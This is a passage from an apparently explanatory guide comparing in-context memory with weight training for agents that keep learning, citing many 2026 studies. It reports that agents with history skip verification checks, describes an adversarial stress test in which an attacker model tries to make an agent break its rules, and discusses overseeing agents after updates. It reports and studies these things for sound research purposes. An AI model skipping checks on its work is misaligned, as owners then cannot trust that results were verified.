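Lack of room in the context can't fully explain why past attempts helped less on the database tasks than on the xarray bugs. By the end of the database tasks, a history that included failed attempts held attempts from 15 to 19 of the 43 earlier tasks. On the xarray bugs, a history that stopped adding attempts when full covered only about three of the 21 earlier tasks, yet success still rose from 13.4% to 35.6%. More likely, a successful bug fix teaches the agent how to find its way around the library and run its tests, while a repaired query contains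 less that helps with the next one.

The set-up is easier for both routes than ordinary deployment. If each attempt has a 13.4% chance of success and all tasks are equally hard, 16 attempts at a task have a 90% chance of including at least one success, so the software usually has a good example to store. If a real user made a request only once, GRPO would have no group of attempts to compare, and the history would fill much more slowly.

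The winning history was also large. Re-reading all of it over 30 turns costs about $0.59 per task at GLM 5.3's cached price, nearly four times as much as the 20,000-token memory in the earlier cost estimate. That would lower the break-even point for training to about 9,100 tasks if the trained agent did as well as the one with history, but here it did worse. Adding no more attempts once the history is full preserves the caching discount, which deleting the oldest attempts would lose.

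### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Agents with history spent less time exploring their environments. They used fewer turns to search and read code on the xarray bugs, almost stopped looking up the apps' documentation in AppWorld, and surveyed the rooms less often in ScienceWorld. Even their successful attempts were shorter than the untrained agent's. GRPO alone raised success but left these habits mostly unchanged.

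The agents also skipped steps they still needed. On the database, they increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. In one AppWorld task, the agent must split a $119 electricity bill equally between the payer and three roommates, so each share is $29.75. In one attempt, the agent with history asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted immediately. The agent with history and GRPO asked for $29.75, read back its three requests, and then submitted. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for the agent with history alone.

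Adding GRPO kept most of the reduction in lookups and brought back some of the checks. Agents more often ran the same test before and after editing code, inspected the final state in AppWorld, and queried the database before answering. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that past attempts encourage shortcuts, and that GRPO can correct shortcuts that lead to a low reward on the current task.

The paper does not show that the checks caused the extra successes, and one of its examples suggests otherwise. On a task about counting orders, the agent with history and GRPO ran a query in every attempt and succeeded in two of 16, while an agent with history and another training method never ran a query and succeeded in six. An agent that has misread the question won't learn this from a query that returns a plausible number.

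An agent finetuned with its history in context may need both the history and the finetuned adapter afterwards. The researchers retested such agents on tasks they had already seen, removing either the history or the adapter. On the xarray bugs, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the history. In AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the original model. Deleting the history after training to save tokens could therefore reduce performance by more than the savings are worth.

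### Eight methods under four kinds of change

The Berkeley researchers took Qwen3-8B through a series of stages and tested it after each one on earlier and later stages. They compared eight methods. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, change only the text in the context. The table covers three of their four tests. The changed-facts column gives scores between 0 and 1 for how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones.

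| Method | How it learns | Changing domains | Changed facts | Yearly drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the prompt | Large gain in finance, then lost almost all of it | Best on new facts (up to 0.24), but stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse on future years |
| ACE | Adds to a playbook | Like GEPA, slightly steadier | Like GEPA, with smaller changes | Fitted past years but not future ones |
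| SFT | Trains on example answers | Below its starting level in at least one domain | Neither learned nor lost facts in a cleaned version of the test | Near chance |
| SDFT | Trains on examples while staying close to its previous version | At or above its starting level in all three | Stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Up to about 62% on future years |
| GRPO | Trains by reward | Below its starting level in at least one domain | New facts 1.6 points above the untrained model on average, with no matching loss on stable facts | Got worse on past and future years |
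| "SDPO" | Trains on pairs of its own answers | Gained in finance and biology | Lost stable facts, but fewer than SDFT | Held up on future years |
| Cartridges | Compresses documents into a small trained cache | Flat or declining | Close to the untrained model | 55% to 58% throughout |
| In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights for each input, then resets them | Flat or declining | Close to the untrained model | 46.9% on average |

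The domain test is the sequence of tool use, finance and biology described earlier, with 500 training examples in each. The three subjects required different answer formats, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. Some of GEPA's drop in finance scores may therefore have happened because a later prompt replaced the formatting instructions, rather than because of lost ability in finance.

The changed facts came from Wikipedia edits between November 2025 and February 2026. Many edits only change wording or layout, so the researchers made a cleaner version that kept real changes of fact and gave credit for partly correct answers. Most of the trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old ones then disappeared. SFT and SDFT stayed at the level of the untrained model. On the last set of changes, GRPO and "SDPO" reached about 0.22, compared with 0.17 without training. GRPO's advantage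 on changed facts appeared in both versions, but SDFT damaged stable facts only in the original.

In the yearly drift test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. GRPO got worse because a noisy reward often reinforced the wrong answer. SDFT scored 62% on the last future-year test, but that score can cover only one year of 50 reports, so it means about 31 correct answers where guessing would give about 25.

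The weight-training methods' poor results in the Berkeley tests may partly reflect too little training. These methods made only about 16 updates per stage, while GRPO made 352 in Mirtaheri and colleagues' database environment, although on smaller batches. Each Berkeley stage took at most an hour on eight H100s, which costs about $64 at Fireworks AI's rate.

### Chained web tasks

The fourth test is the closest to an agent's normal work. In Gmail, for example, the agent creates a label, renames it and then applies the renamed label to an email, so each step depends on the one before. The tasks had one, three, five or ten steps, and the agent had to complete them all to succeed.

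An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate at every chain length, for example from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains. The researchers also finetuned Qwen3-8B on successful attempts by larger models. Before finetuning, it never completed a chain of more than one step. Afterwards it succeeded on 60.0% of single steps, 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

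These results can't show whether a playbook or finetuning is better, because the large model got the playbook and the small one got the finetuning. The amount of experience differed too. Each playbook came from 25 to 30 chains, while the finetuning for three-step chains used 1,224 successful trajectories. The playbook runs also had no held-out chains, so the agent may have practised on some of the test chains.

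The test does show that both routes can help within one application. The small model, trained on successful attempts by an untrained 32-billion-parameter model, also did better than that model on three-step chains (40.0% against 32.4%). An owner with many successful attempts by a large model could use them to train a model a quarter of the size to do the same work.

### Whether a shared environment explains the difference

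One way to reconcile the two studies is that retained history works better when the tasks share an environment, while short prompts do worse when the subject changes. The Berkeley results fit this explanation fairly well, since ACE helped when all the tasks were in one web application but did worse when the model moved from finance to biology.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) shows how a change of subject can cause errors. Its experiments optimized the software around a fixed model, including rules for choosing a prompt template. One template allowed several labels per answer, which suits legal cases with more than one charge. The rules then selected the same template for bank customers' messages, each of which needs exactly one label. The agent labeled the message "I need a new card and I live in the United States" as both ordering a card and country support, but only country support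 was correct.

A change of environment does not always hurt, however. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested agents' histories in environments where they had not been collected. History from each of the other three environments raised success on the xarray bugs but lowered it in AppWorld. History barely helped on the financial database, even though that is a single shared environment. In the yearly drift test, the subject never changed, yet both prompt methods still got worse on future years, probably because the signal was weak.

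One group kept whole attempts and the other kept a rewritten prompt or a playbook, so that difference may also explain the results. Nobody has run GEPA in Mirtaheri and colleagues' four environments or pasted whole attempts into the context during the Berkeley domain test. In Hu and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, trajectories from simpler tasks lowered success on cleaning tasks, which suggests that whole attempts would also work less well when the task changes.

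Much of the forgetting in the domain test happens because one prompt has to serve all three subjects. An owner can save GEPA's finance prompt and reload it whenever a financial question arrives, and can do the same with a LoRA adapter, as long as the software can tell which subject a question belongs to. An agent that has to handle mixed or unlabelled requests faces the harder problem that the Berkeley researchers tested.

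### A case where training won clearly

Whether the record of past attempts contains something the next task needs may be a better predictor than whether the tasks share an environment. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where the record mostly lacks what the next task needs. An agent built on Qwen3-8B had to follow a set of rules in its instructions while another model tried to trick it into breaking them. The attacker had three tries per scenario and learned from each failure. Each new scenario had a new combination of rules.

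The agent went through 100 scenarios once, in five groups of 20, so GRPO was unusable. The system instead stored each attempt and reused it for up to 25 or 50 updates to a LoRA adapter, depending on the training method. It trained the adapter in the background and loaded the new version while the agent kept working, which took two H100s.

| Method | Success on later scenarios not yet seen | Loss on earlier scenarios | Final success on all scenarios |
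|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | | 27.2% |
| Feedback notes in context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (trains by reward, without groups) | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The final column includes scenarios that the agents trained on, so the success rate on unseen scenarios is the fairer measure of learning. On those, the self-distilled agent still scored more than twice as high as the agent with notes.

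Fallah and colleagues explain why notes help an attacker more than a defender. An attacker needs only one trick that works, and its notes on past successes help it find another. A defender has to follow every rule at once, and notes about old attacks don't cover new rules. The defender needs a general habit of putting its instructions ahead of the user's message, which training can build.

The notes were also a weak version of in-context adaptation. They recorded each attacker's message, the verdict and the feedback, but not the agent's responses, and the software dropped the oldest notes once the prompt reached 20,000 tokens. Mirtaheri and colleagues' best history kept whole successful attempts and had nearly four times the space. The agent might have done better if it could have read its own successful replies.

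Training was less dependable than the averages suggest. A learning rate that was too high ruined the agent within one or two groups of scenarios. With REINFORCE++, reusing each attempt for up to 25 updates worked best, but allowing 50 made the agent collapse. Anyone who trains a live agent this way needs a test that catches a collapse before it affects users.

These studies use the name SDPO for two different methods. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, or Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which the model learns to match the outputs it produces when it has extra feedback in its context. Fallah and colleagues and Mirtaheri and colleagues used versions of this method. The Berkeley researchers cite the same paper, but their "SDPO" trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones, so their results are not evidence about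 self-distillation.

Even the two studies that used self-distillation got opposite results. It was the best method in Fallah and colleagues' test, but in Mirtaheri and colleagues' four environments it scored 27.1%, while an agent that learned nothing scored 28.8%. Mirtaheri and colleagues used three training steps per task for self-distillation and eight for GRPO, and their tasks were long sequences of actions instead of single replies.

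### What a model can do with what it has learned

A lesson is more useful if the agent can apply it to a question with a different form. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) compared how well Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did this when it was given the same information in context or through finetuning. The facts were invented, so the model could not already know the answers.

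One of their tests used descriptions of fictional celebrities. The model was given sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and then had to pick the director's name when given the description. It was almost always right with all the sentences in its context, but almost always wrong after finetuning on them. The finetuned model preferred names that had appeared as answers during training, whatever the question.

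Putting information in context also worked better than finetuning on made-up comparisons (if femps are more dangerous than glons, glons are less dangerous than femps) and on simple logical deductions. The gap was smaller for 2,200 documents about a connected system of animals and objects, where related facts gave the finetuned model other ways to reach the answer. Neither method did well when the model had to infer everything about a category from a single fact.

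So training the database agent on "electronics prices are in cents" may not prepare it to answer "which product group has prices in cents?". With a note in its context, it could probably use the fact in either direction. This extrapolates from results about facts to an agent's work, and the researchers tested only one family of models.

To fix this, the researchers put the training documents in the model's context, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the finetuning data. Finetuning then matched or beat putting the documents in context on many of the tests. This method takes extra compute during training, but the agent doesn't have to re-read the facts later.

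With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, learning in context worked less well than plain finetuning on some tests, including deductions. Small models may therefore benefit less from notes than large ones, although Qwen3.5-9B benefited greatly from its history. The researchers also taught the model an invented procedure for changing mathematical expressions, in which 3ˣ becomes x³ and a sine becomes a "meep". With few examples, learning in context worked better than finetuning. Adding examples steadily improved the finetuning results but hardly changed the in-context ones.

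### When both are needed

Better software or notes can supply information an agent lacks, but if the agent has the information and can't use it, those changes may do little until training improves the model. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found both situations in small Qwen3.5 models with two and four billion parameters. The researchers alternated between finetuning the model and searching for better code for the software that controls what the model sees, how it uses tools and when it stops.

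On questions that required searching Wikipedia, improving the software alone matched the best result from finetuning with far fewer attempts. On mathematics problems, it achieved almost nothing until a small round of finetuning, after which the same kind of search began to work. Alternating between the two beat either method alone by between 7.67 and 24.38 points. The reported scores are the best each method reached on the test set, so they somewhat overstate the performance of all the methods.

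Alternating small steps of finetuning and software search also worked better than finishing the finetuning before starting the software search, by 5.32 points on the search questions and 9.16 on mathematics. One reason to alternate is that guidance written for the old model can mislead the finetuned one. *JoMoHa* (2026) raises the same concern. Its system, which trains the model and improves the software together, reached 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for training the weights alone and 80.5% for improving the software alone.

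### Matching the route to the conditions

An owner can start by checking whether the provider offers training for the model, because without it the agent can only adapt in context. An owner who can train should next check whether a program can tell success from failure. GRPO got worse in the yearly drift test because its reward was close to noise, but GEPA and ACE did no better on future years. When the reward is that poor, fixing the grader helps more than either finetuning or adapting in context.

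The choice also depends on what the agent has to learn. Table names, units and the steps of a procedure fit easily in the context, where the agent can use them on the next task. Following its instructions over an attacker's message is a habit the agent needs in every reply, and Fallah and colleagues' agent learned it from training but not from notes. Lessons that no longer fit in the context are also a reason to use training, or a memory that the agent can search.

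How stable a fact is matters because a note is easier to correct than a weight, but outdated notes still have to be corrected. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) tested methods on questions about events from January 2024 to October 2025. In its example, the world's richest person changed six times in that period. Most existing methods struggled, including ordinary retrieval and several methods that train the model. Ordinary retrieval looks for similar text, and an old fact can be just as similar to the question as the current one.

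Their own method, Chronos, gives every fact a date and ranks it by

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ/τ)

Δ is the time between the fact's date and the period the question is about, α sets the balance between the two parts, and τ sets how fast a fact loses relevance. Suppose α is 0.5, τ is 30 days, and two notes about prices each have a similarity of 0.8. A note from the right period scores 0.90, and one 60 days away scores 0.47. After the database migration, dated notes would let the software rank the new price column above the old one.

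In Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, small sets of tasks were enough for GRPO to help, but the agents made 32 attempts at each task, or between 672 and 1,408 attempts per environment. Recovering the cost of training takes far more tasks, often tens of thousands at current prices for cached tokens.

For the database agent, most of these conditions favor adapting in context. The agent gets few questions, has only a handful of facts to learn, and goes through a migration halfway. Training would make more sense if it often wrote faulty queries on every database, because that weakness would affect every new customer. When the conditions conflict, Mirtaheri and colleagues' results support keeping successful attempts in the context first and adding GRPO only if the agent still skips checks or fails on tasks that its notes should cover.

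| Condition | Keep lessons in the context when | Train the weights when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | The agent will do dozens to a few thousand tasks in the environment | The agent will do tens of thousands, or its owner can run many attempts at each training task | Mirtaheri and colleagues: history gained 20.6 points and GRPO 8.2 on small sets of tasks |
| Stability of the environment | Facts change, and someone can date, correct and delete entries | Facts stay the same until training pays for itself, or they change but the skill needed does not | Liu and colleagues on changing facts, Fallah and colleagues on changing attacks |
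| Size of what must be learned | It is a set of facts or procedures that fits in the context | It is a habit needed on every task, or more material than the agent can read or search | Lampinen and colleagues: context was better with few examples, and finetuning improved with more |
| Quality of the reward | Success is hard to score automatically, but a person or a written error message can explain failures | A program can check the result, and the agent succeeds at least sometimes | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*: GRPO learned changed facts but got worse with a noisy reward |
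| Access to the weights | The model is closed, or its provider may soon retire it | The weights are public, or the provider offers training and will keep serving the result | OpenAI's withdrawal of finetuning |

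## Moving lessons from the context into the weights

Some of the database agent's notes will stay useful much longer than others. The note that electronics prices are in cents applies to one product group, and only until someone changes the database. The rule "check the unit of a price column before averaging it" applies to nearly every question about prices, on any database. The agent's owner can leave the note about cents in the context and train the agent to follow the general rule without needing that rule in the context. Researchers call this training step consolidation.

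### When a lesson should leave the context

A lesson is a good candidate for the weights if the agent uses it in nearly every task, since the software would otherwise load it into the context every time. It should also be stable, because correcting it later takes more training. The case for moving a lesson is strongest when it takes up space in the context that the agent needs for newer experience.

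Saving money is rarely a good enough reason to move a single lesson into the weights. With GLM 5.3 and caching, reading a 500-token lesson at each of 30 turns costs less than half a cent per task. Saving room in the context matters more. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), agents added to their notes as they played simple games. Success rose at first and then levelled off, which the paper attributes to the notes filling the context. The experiments also capped the notes at 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, so the cap may be part of the cause.

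*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that frequent weight updates make a model less stable, and that not every trajectory contains something general enough to train on. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory for continual learning, recommends updating the weights infrequently and keeping experience in a long-term memory between updates.

An agent trained on a lesson may still need its written record. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) therefore decides separately whether to train on a skill and whether to remove its records from the searchable memory. It trains a LoRA adapter on a skill if the agent already performs it well, or if the memory holds at least two successful demonstrations from a stronger model. It then tests the trained model on held-out actions without the records. It removes the records only if the trained model scores above 50% and does about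 as well as the original model with the records.

The researchers tried this on HotpotQA questions, with 600 stored records covering five skills. Three skills passed. On a fourth, the trained model did worse than the original model with its records. On the fifth, it did better than the original but stayed below 50%.

| What happens to the records after training | Searchable records | Score on new questions (F1) |
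|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 600 | 71.1 |
| Remove those of skills that pass the test | 269 | 70.9 |
| Remove the same number at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Remove nearly all of them at once | 13 | 66.8 |

Using the test, the owner could remove more than half the records while losing almost no accuracy, whereas removing them straight after training lowered accuracy by more than four points.

### Self-distillation step by step

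Distillation trains a student model to match the outputs of a teacher model. In self-distillation, the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher has the lesson in its context. In the simplest version, the model answers a set of questions with the lesson in context and is then trained to give the same answers without it.

This version has a weakness. The student practises only on answers that the teacher wrote, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own answers, avoids the problem:

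1. The student gets a task without the lesson and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the lesson, the task and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but at each position in the answer it gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. The software compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's at each position.
4. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

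Let *p*ₜ be the student's probabilities for token *t* and *q*ₜ the teacher's. For an answer of *n* tokens, the loss is

*L* = (1/*n*) Σₜ KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ), where KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

and the second sum runs over the possible tokens *v*.

Suppose the database agent has found a price column and can either average it immediately or look at a few rows first. It looks first with probability 0.1 without the rule about units, and 0.9 with the rule in context. The KL divergence at this point is 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9, or 1.76. If training raises the student's probability of looking first without the rule to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04.

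In self-distillation, the student and the teacher agree wherever the rule makes no difference, so the loss there is close to zero. Training on outside examples also pushes the model to copy their author's wording, length and order of reasoning, which changes the weights without teaching the lesson. This difference is the main reason to expect less forgetting from self-distillation.

The evidence for this is good but incomplete. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on medical answers without any reasoning. Ordinary finetuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300. Self-distillation on the same answers raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses only to about 4,200 tokens.

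The researchers also measured how far a model moved from its original behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model was 1.26 after ordinary finetuning and 0.68 for the original model with an example in its context. The model with the example is only the teacher, though, and the trained student could end up further from the original.

How much the model forgets also depends on the lesson. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats the teacher as a mixture of old and new behaviour, in proportions that depend on the lesson. A lesson that greatly changes the teacher's behaviour can therefore still cause forgetting. In one of the Berkeley tests, self-distillation halved the model's score on facts that had not changed.

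### Demonstrations, feedback and notes

The three best-known versions differ in what they put in the teacher's context.

SDFT, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, gives the teacher a demonstration of a good answer to each question and instructs it to answer in its own way. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. In theory the loss should be the one above, but swapping *p* and *q* gave better results.

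Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on science questions, tool use and medical questions, one after another. With self-distillation finetuning (SDFT), the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary finetuning its performance on each skill fell as soon as it started learning another. They also taught it about natural disasters from 2025, which it could not already know about. On questions that depended on these facts without asking for them directly, it scored 98% with SDFT and 80% with ordinary finetuning.

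SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary finetuning and four times the training time. It also needs a model that learns well from its context. On science questions, it scored lower than ordinary finetuning with a model of 3 billion parameters, but four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion.

SDPO uses the feedback on the student's own attempt, such as an error message. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, a model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher rereads the original code with this feedback and lowers the probability of the part that includes *n*. The credit for each token is

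log(*q*ₜ(*v*)/*p*ₜ(*v*))

which is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely, unlike GRPO's uniform credit.

An eight-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% on competitive programming problems when trained with SDPO and 41.2% when trained with GRPO. The model had trained on these same problems using half of each problem's tests, and was scored on all of the tests. On new science and tool-use questions, SDPO's lead was smaller, 70.2% to 66.6%. Averaging SDPO's credit over each answer, instead of giving each token its own credit, lowered its score but still beat GRPO, so both the feedback and the finer credit helped.

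SDPO did not eliminate forgetting. Average performance on other abilities fell from 43.5 to 42.4, compared with 41.8 for GRPO.

On-policy context distillation (OPCD) is the closest match to an agent with a memory, because it uses notes from many earlier attempts. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a model solve 30 problems and write general lessons from each, without seeing any correct answers. They then trained the model on new problems to match a teacher that had these notes in its context. Before training, accuracy on mathematics was 75.0% without notes and 79.0% with the best set of notes in context. After training, it was 80.9% without notes.

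### Systems that repeat the process

Online Experiential Learning (OEL) turns OPCD into a loop. The agent plays a game, writes notes on its attempts, and learns the notes through distillation. The improved agent then collects new attempts for the next round, and no step needs a numerical reward.

OEL also avoids running many copies of the environment. It cuts recorded attempts off at each turn, and the student writes only the next response. Training can therefore run on the developer's servers without access to the customer's system. Each round used 1,280 or 6,400 of these samples.

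The researchers tested OEL on Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid with two holes, and Sokoban, where it pushes a box to a target. They withheld the rules, so the agent had to discover them. Success rates rose from round to round, and by the third round the agent's responses in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter than at the start.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, define two measures for comparing such results. The consolidation rate is the share of the lesson's benefit that remains after the lesson leaves the context:

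consolidation rate = (score after training − original score) / (original score with the lesson − original score)

The retention rate is the model's score on unrelated tasks after training, divided by its score before. The next table gives the consolidation rate for published results.

| Lesson in context | Task | Original score | With the lesson | After training, without it | Consolidation rate |
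|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right article for each question (SDFT) | Facts about 2025 disasters | 0% | 91% | 89% | 98% |
| Best of many sets of notes (OPCD) | Sokoban | 9.4% | 48.4% | 53.9% | 114% |
| Best of many sets of notes (OPCD) | Frozen Lake | 6.3% | 31.4% | 38.3% | 127% |
| The model's own notes (OEL) | Sokoban | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% | 130% |
| The model's own notes (OEL) | Frozen Lake | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% | 144% |
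| Notes from a larger model (OEL) | Frozen Lake | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 144% |
| Raw trajectories (OEL) | Sokoban | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% | 9% |

A rate can exceed 100% because training gives the model practice on tasks that the notes did not come from. The OPCD figures are somewhat inflated because Ye and colleagues kept the version of the model that did best on the test set, while OEL used the final version each time.

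Raw trajectories were nearly useless here, while Mirtaheri and colleagues got their best results from keeping whole attempts in context, probably because they kept only successful ones. In Sokoban, the untrained agent failed more than 90% of the time, so its trajectories mostly recorded failures. A larger model's notes also helped less than the agent's own notes, perhaps because they described strategies the smaller model couldn't carry out.

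The games are tiny, and the agents still failed most of the time after a round of training. So OEL is evidence that the loop works, but there isn't evidence yet that it would help an agent with 30-turn tasks in a real database.

Cortex, from ByteDance, is a method for adding many lessons in sequence. The model reads a lesson, writes questions that the lesson would help answer, and answers them with the lesson in context. Training then teaches a copy of the model to answer them without the lesson. Each lesson gets its own small set of new weights, and all earlier weights stay frozen. Training also repeats questions from earlier lessons, with new answers from the model as it was just before the current update. After 50 successive factual edits to a 14-billion-parameter model, Cortex had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. AlphaEdit, a method designed specifically for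 editing facts, reached 22.7% and 96.0%.

*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, June 2026) introduced TMEM, a method that updates the weights in the middle of a task. When the context is full, the agent writes questions and answers about what it has learned so far. A short round of ordinary finetuning on these pairs updates a LoRA adapter. The software then empties the context, and the agent continues with the updated weights and no written summary.

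TMEM trains only one of the adapter's two matrices so that a few training steps are enough. It sets the other from the directions in which the original weights have the strongest effect. Reinforcement learning beforehand also teaches the base model to write pairs that are useful for training. With models of four and eight billion parameters, TMEM did better than written summaries and retrieval on long conversations and on searches with several goals. But clearing the context straight after the update is risky, because the agent loses any detail that the pairs left out or that training failed to store.

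*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), from Google, proposes a periodic "sleep" phase that turns what a model picked up in context into lasting weights. A consolidation stage distils the new knowledge into the network, and a dreaming stage follows. Anthropic's dreaming, by contrast, edits notes and leaves the weights alone. A summary of the paper gives scores of 79.2% for Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 80% for another model on few-shot ARC puzzles. Without the same models' scores before sleep, these figures can't show how much the sleep phase contributed.

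### Adapting the weights and the context together

An owner can also keep improving both the notes and the weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) use text for what is specific to a task and weights for general ability. In each cycle of their method, Fast-Slow Training, GEPA first evolves four or eight prompts for the current model. The model then gets six reinforcement learning updates, with the attempts at each problem divided evenly among the prompts. The updates score each attempt against the average for all attempts at the same problem, as in GRPO.

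With an eight-billion-parameter model, this method matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the training steps on predicting code output and checking facts. On mathematics, reinforcement learning alone needed 1.4 times as many steps. These counts include only weight updates, not the attempts used in the prompt search.

The researchers also fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off. On code output, the estimated ceiling was 47.4% for the combined method and 43.0% for reinforcement learning alone. On fact checking, the ceilings were 25.0% and 17.3%. Prompt optimization alone also had a lower ceiling than the combined method, so in these tasks the prompt and the weights each limited what optimizing the other could achieve.

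Because the prompts contained part of what the model had learned, the weights changed less. At the same score, the KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower, and the model stayed better able to learn. In one run where the task changed every 200 steps, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy in the code stage from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%.

Kim and colleagues found that the software around the model limited performance on search questions, while the weights limited it on mathematics. A version of their method that could change only the prompts in that software scored 4.15 to 13.00 points lower, so an agent's tools, error messages and stopping rules are worth improving along with its instructions. Alternating small updates to the software and the weights overtook the approach of finishing one before starting the other, after 29% as many attempts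 on search questions and 49% as many on mathematics.

The ENGRAM results, like those of Mirtaheri and colleagues, support keeping both memory and training. In ALFWorld, ENGRAM succeeded 82.1% of the time with memory alone, 85.1% with training alone and 90.3% with both.

An owner can test whether distillation is likely to help by putting the lesson in the context and checking whether the agent's score rises. If it does, the model can use the lesson, and distillation can train it to do so without the lesson in context. If the score doesn't rise, the teacher (the model with the lesson in context) is no better than the student (the model without it). The agent may then need training by reward or on examples from a stronger model.

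### Testing an update before accepting it

A wrong lesson does more lasting damage in the weights than in a note. In Ye and colleagues' Frozen Lake experiment, one note described the holes as walls. Its advice to avoid them was still right, but an agent that mistakes a hole for a wall might think it can safely bump into it.

The defence is to test lessons in the context before training on them. When Ye and colleagues chose sets of notes at random, the success rate was 20.2% with the notes in context and 26.5% after training. When they chose the set that scored best on separate game maps, it was 31.4% in context and 38.3% after training. An owner should test each lesson on new tasks, including tasks where it could do harm, and reject it if it doesn't beat the stateless baseline on the new tasks. For a rule about electronics prices, the tasks where it could do harm would include questions about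 the other product groups.

Updates can also interfere with one another. After each one, the owner should rerun the tests for every earlier lesson that is still true, along with a fixed set of tests for general abilities. The general results should be compared with the original model's, as in Cortex, because small losses add up. A model that loses 0.5% at each update looks almost unchanged each time, but after 50 updates it has lost 22%. A drop may also be temporary, as Palit and colleagues found, so a second test is worthwhile before discarding an expensive update.

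The teacher can also cause interference, because if it changes along with the student, its errors feed back into training. In Sokoban, OPCD reached 53.9% with a frozen teacher but 18.8% when the teacher shared the student's changing weights. SDPO had the same problem, reaching 36.1% with a fully changing teacher, 48.8% with a frozen one and about 50% with teachers that changed slowly. A frozen or slowly changing teacher is therefore the safer default.

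The student can pick up habits that make sense only when the lesson is in context. The models Shenfeld and colleagues trained sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss fixed this. SDPO's teacher tended to repeat the student's mistakes when it had the failed attempt in its context. It got the same result as the student 30% of the time, compared with 10% without the attempt.

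Mirtaheri and colleagues saw agents skip checks when past attempts were in their context, and distilling from such agents could make the habit permanent. That would be more harmful than a habit of referring to text that isn't there. Before accepting an update, an owner can test for both habits by running the agent with no lessons in its context. The owner can search its answers for references to missing text, and compare how often it tests its work before submitting with how often it did so before the update.

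There is no simple way to remove one lesson from an adapter that holds several, and removing the whole adapter also removes the good lessons. In ENGRAM's main experiments, each new adapter started from the original model, so an owner could leave out the records behind a bad lesson and train again, though this would take another full training run. In Cortex, each lesson has its own weights, but the model learned later lessons with the earlier ones in place, so removing an early lesson may disturb later ones.

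The owner therefore has to prepare for removal before the update goes live by saving the previous version, archiving the lesson and its trajectories, and reloading the old version once to confirm that its test scores come back. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) builds a similar safeguard into the update itself. A 27-billion-parameter model edits its own weights without gradients, tests the edit on practice problems set aside for this, and then submits or withdraws it. Withdrawing the edit leaves the version in use unchanged.

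## Overseeing an agent that keeps changing

An owner who saved the previous version can undo a bad update, but first has to notice the problem. A safety test result applies to the agent as it was on the day of the test. Suppose the database agent refuses to list reviewers' home addresses in a March test. By June it has 200 new notes and an adapter, and nobody has tested it with those additions.

Developers also have less control over what an agent learns after release. Beforehand, they choose the training tasks and can drop any that reward bad behaviour, but a deployed agent learns from whatever its users ask for and whatever earns a good rating. An agent that saves notes on what it reads can also pick up material that the developer deliberately left out of training.

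### What each route allows an overseer to do

| Task | Lessons kept as text | Lessons trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Read what the agent learned | Open the file | Infer it from the agent's behaviour |
| Trace a lesson to its source | Follow a link to the trajectory, if the software saved one | Identify the training run, but rarely the attempt responsible |
| Undo one lesson | Restore the old entry and correct anything the agent derived from it | Return to an earlier version and lose everything learned since, or train again |
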